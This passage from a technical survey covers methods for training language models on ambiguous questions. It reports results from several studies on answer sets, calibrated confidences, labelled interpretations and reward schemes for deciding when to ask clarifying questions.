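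A second version extends the single-answer confidence reward. The model states a confidence for each answer, and the reward falls by the average squared error of those confidences. For Georgia, the best confidences are 60% and 40%, which earn 0.76 on average, while 100% and 0% earn 0.60.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three datasets. DDXPlus gives a patient's symptoms and history and accepts several diagnoses. HotPotQA, again with some of the evidence removed, accepts one answer. MBPP contains short programming tasks that different programs can solve. For comparison, they drew three independent samples from models trained to give one answer:

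| Dataset | Training | Coverage | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Single answers | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Medical diagnosis | Sets | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Missing evidence | Single answers | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| Missing evidence | Sets | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Coding | Single answers | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Coding | Sets | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

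The paper defines coverage as the share of a set's answers that are right. But the coding score for sets is above 1, so the coding figures must instead count the correct programs in each set. Comparing coverage within a dataset is therefore safer than comparing it between datasets.

For models trained on sets, the accuracy column refers to the first answer in the set. In medicine this accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42, which leaves a user who reads only the first line worse off. It may have fallen because the reward counts right answers regardless of their order, and so does not encourage the model to put its best diagnosis first.

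The jump in coding accuracy from 0.29 to 0.49 is limited evidence that training on sets also improves single answers, because the comparison model was weak. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.34 when simply asked for three programs, so training on single answers had not helped much on this dataset.

Asking a model trained on single answers for three answers gives part of the gain from training on sets. When evidence was missing, coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.23, over half of that gain. In medicine it rose from 0.62 to 0.67, less than a third of the gain, and in coding it did not rise.

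A set of three answers also takes fewer tokens than three separate replies, because the model reasons about the case only once. In medicine, the set took 57% of the tokens needed for three separate replies, which is still about 1.7 times as many as one reply. Larger sets included more of the accepted diagnoses but also more wrong ones, so the share of right answers fell from 78% with two answers to 62% with five.

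The confidence reward improved calibration within each kind of training. These are the calibration errors (ECE) for the top answer:

| Training | Medical diagnosis | Missing evidence | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Single answers, with confidence | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Sets, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Sets, with confidence | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

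When evidence was missing, training on sets made the top answer's calibration worse (0.31 compared with 0.13). Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 100%. That total is correct only if one of the three answers is certain to be right, but on these questions the set contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. The reward allowed lower totals, but the model never learned to give them.

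As with a single answer, the confidences don't show why there is doubt, so the user still needs to see "US state" and "country" beside the figures.

### Answers labelled with their meanings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to write up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. One of their examples is the database request "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different query.

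The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous. For an ambiguous question it is *recall*, the share of accepted answers that the reply contains. For a clear question it is *precision*, the share of the reply's answers that are accepted. The table compares the ambiguous Georgia question with a version that specifies the US state:

| Reply | Ambiguous question, recall | Clear question, precision |
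|---|---|---|
| The state's figure | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both figures | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both figures and three others | 1 | 0.2 |

A reward based only on recall would let the model list five answers to every question without penalty. If the reward measured only precision, the state's figure alone would earn 1 on the ambiguous question too, so adding the second figure would not raise the reward.

The model must judge whether a question is ambiguous. If it assigns probability u to the Georgia question being ambiguous, giving one figure earns an average reward of 1 − u/2, and giving two earns ½ + u/2. It should therefore give both when u is above one half.

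Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B on Abg-CoQA, which has questions about short passages, and on Ambrosia, which has requests to databases. Most of the examples were clear, so they repeated the ambiguous ones until these outnumbered the clear ones three to one. "Full coverage" below is the share of ambiguous questions for which the reply contained every accepted answer:

| Method | Passages, full coverage | Passages, precision on clear questions | Databases, full coverage | Databases, precision on clear questions |
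|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Imitation of example answers | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Both rewards | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Both rewards, without repeated examples | 15.5% | 82.1% | 9.2% | 81.7% |

The two rewards gave the best coverage on both datasets. On a third dataset, also of database requests but not used in training, the model covered every reading for 49.1% of questions, compared with 9.1% after imitation.

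More computing power did not match the effect of this training. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from March 2026, received the same instructions but covered every reading of at most 16.0% of the Ambrosia requests, even at its highest reasoning effort. Ten separate answers from the untrained Qwen model, taken together, never covered every reading of an Ambrosia request.

Three people checked samples of the pairs and judged that the interpretation fitted its answer about 90% of the time. Training without written interpretations gave almost the same coverage, but readers can use the interpretations to choose an answer.

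The main weakness is false ambiguity, where the model treats a clear question as ambiguous. On clear questions about passages, only 40.7% of the listed answers were right. Training neither caused nor fixed this, since the untrained model scored 40.6%. Repeating the ambiguous examples probably contributed, because it raised the share of ambiguous questions in the passage data from about 11% to 75%. A model that learned the new mix perfectly would put the chance of ambiguity above one half even for questions whose original chance was only about 4%. For the database data, that original chance is about 13%, and false ambiguity was much less common.

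Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving extra interpretations is better than silently guessing wrong. That is reasonable when a query deletes records, but less so when someone asks a plain question and must sort through two or three answers.

### Why scoring the next response undervalues questions

When a question has many meanings, a response may not have room to list an answer for each. One trivia dataset that Saparina and Lapata used includes a question with 41 interpretations. Asking a clarifying question avoids the long list, but the benefit comes a turn later, as with the safe action in the earlier decision problem.

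If γ is the weight on the next turn, asking which Georgia was meant is worth γ − c, compared with 0.6 for answering at once. A grader who scores only the current response sets γ to zero, so the question is worth −c, however useful the conversation would have been.

Preference training has this flaw when raters compare single responses. Suppose raters who asked for Georgia's population compare "About 11 million" with "Which Georgia do you mean?" The 60% who mean the state choose the figure because it answers their question. Showing them the rest of the conversation may not change the result, because they get the same figure a turn sooner without the clarifying question.

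Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, score each response by how many users end up with the right answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a question with several accepted answers and create one simulated user for each.
2. Generate several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let each user reply to each clarifying question, and let the model answer.
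4. Rank the responses by the share of users who received the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

When the query is about Georgia's population, a good clarifying question satisfies both simulated users, while giving the state's figure satisfies only one. But if the model doesn't know the country's population, the clarifying question also satisfies only one, and the method breaks the tie in favour of the direct answer. The method therefore teaches the model to ask when it can use the reply, not whenever a query is ambiguous.

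They trained three small models on questions that people had typed into Google. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of accepted answers found with the share of given answers that are right:

| Policy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the later turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
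| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the later turn | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by the later turn added 4 to 6 points over an ordinary reward model. The gain over answering directly is harder to interpret, because asking also helped on unambiguous questions, raising Llama 3's F1 on them from 31.2 to 42.9. The simulated user, GPT-4, saw the expected answer before replying. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the rest could still contain hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

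The models that could choose asked for clarification about 60% of the time. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, barely above the 52.1% from asking at random equally often. A separate classifier reached 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask gave a slightly lower F1 than the model's own choices. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model can't make use of a clarification for some ambiguous questions.

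The same idea helps with longer tasks. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several further turns after each response and rewards the response for the success of the whole task, with a penalty for length and a bonus for engaging the user. On mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed gradually, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 16.5%, compared with 12.5% when the model was instructed to ask questions instead. The trained model also wrote less per conversation, about 2,370 tokens compared with 2,900.

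In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant's help, Wu and colleagues' training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, so good questions can save more time than they take. Instructions alone were less reliable, and the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

### Learning when to ask

A model that asks at the wrong moments can do worse than one that never asks. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests this with a shop assistant. A customer asks, for example, "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant has a list of the items the customer could mean. Naming the right item earns a reward of 1, naming a wrong one earns −1, and each question the assistant asks subtracts 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right jacket and then naming it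 earns 0.9.

Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 52% of the clear cases and 26% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for always answering directly. Most of its questions offered to add something to the basket or help in another way, so the answers would give the model no information about the jacket.

Training the model to imitate an ideal questioner raised its reward to 0.938. The model then asked a question in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, but clear cases were easy to recognise because their lists contained only one item. Asking again when one question was not enough was harder. Further training with GRPO did not help, and in one of five runs the model largely stopped asking second questions, which lowered its reward to 0.881. GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so it reinforces a useful question and a redundant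 one equally.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy got better results by freezing the imitating model and training a small separate component to choose between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer. This reached 0.940 in all five runs. The component almost always kept asking until only one item remained possible.

Outside a shop with a fixed list, the model has to work out for itself whether several meanings are possible. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B for this on questions about financial tables, using three rewards. The first scores the final answer. The second scores each clarifying question by how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model:

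0.3 × [ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)]

If the reply "the country" raises the probability of the correct Georgia figure from 40% to 99%, the question scores 0.3 × ln(0.99/0.40), or about 0.27. A vague request for more context might only get the reply "I'm asking about Georgia". That would leave the probability at 40%, so the request would score zero.

The third reward concerns timing. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and gets 0 for answering one directly. The table shows the effect of each reward:

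| Rewards | Answer score (F1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and usefulness | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and timing | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The top row is surprising at first, because the answer reward already favours asking and these questions carry no penalty. However, the model never asked in tests before this training began, and a better option can stay rare if the model seldom samples it, as with the Georgia reply that gave both figures. The timing reward solves this by penalizing every conversation in which the model fails to ask about an ambiguous query.

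### The price of unnecessary questions

The model asks about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 queries, it would ask about roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About 61% of the queries it asks about would need no question.

Because of these false alarms, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty per question is smaller. Suppose clarification raises the chance of a right answer by 0.4 for every ambiguous query, as it does for the Georgia question. With perfect detection, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 0.4. With this model's error rates, the penalty must be below about 0.16.

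The timing reward helps explain the false alarms. If a query is ambiguous with probability u, asking earns 0.6u − 0.3 on average and answering directly earns −0.3u. Asking is better whenever u exceeds one third, so the model should ask about many queries that it considers probably clear. A developer could raise this threshold with a larger penalty for needless questions, but the model would then miss more ambiguous queries.

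On NQ Open, a set of Google queries, the same model asked what was meant only 9.4% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it does not ask too often. But Zhang and colleagues cite annotators who found 56% of such queries ambiguous. By that standard, the model asked too rarely about these queries, though it asked too often about financial tables.

### Where the labels come from

Most of these methods need training questions with several accepted answers, but the number found depends on how hard annotators look. In the Google queries, 10% of the training questions have more than one distinct answer, compared with 42% of the development questions, which more people annotated. When annotators set out to find every reading, the share rose to 56%. A question with one listed answer may therefore be ambiguous, and a precision reward would then penalize the model for giving other valid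 answers. Berant and colleagues also found the opposite error, listed interpretations that were not plausible, and used another model to remove questions it judged clear.

The labels also rarely record how many users intend each meaning. Berant and colleagues treat all the meanings of a question as equally likely, Zhang and colleagues create one simulated user per answer, and the recall reward gives every accepted answer the same weight. The distortion is small for Georgia, where equal weighting makes a guess appear to be worth 0.5 instead of 0.6. Asking a question therefore seems worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.5, when the true limit is 0.4.

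The distortion is large when one meaning is much more common than the other. Suppose 99% of the people who ask for the population of Paris mean the French capital and 1% mean the city in Texas. Asking which one they meant is then worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is below 0.01, but training on equal shares of the two meanings again puts the limit at 0.5. If the penalty falls between those limits, the model would learn to question everyone, although only 1% mean Texas. To learn how common each meaning is, the model needs examples from many users who typed the same words, together with what each of them meant.
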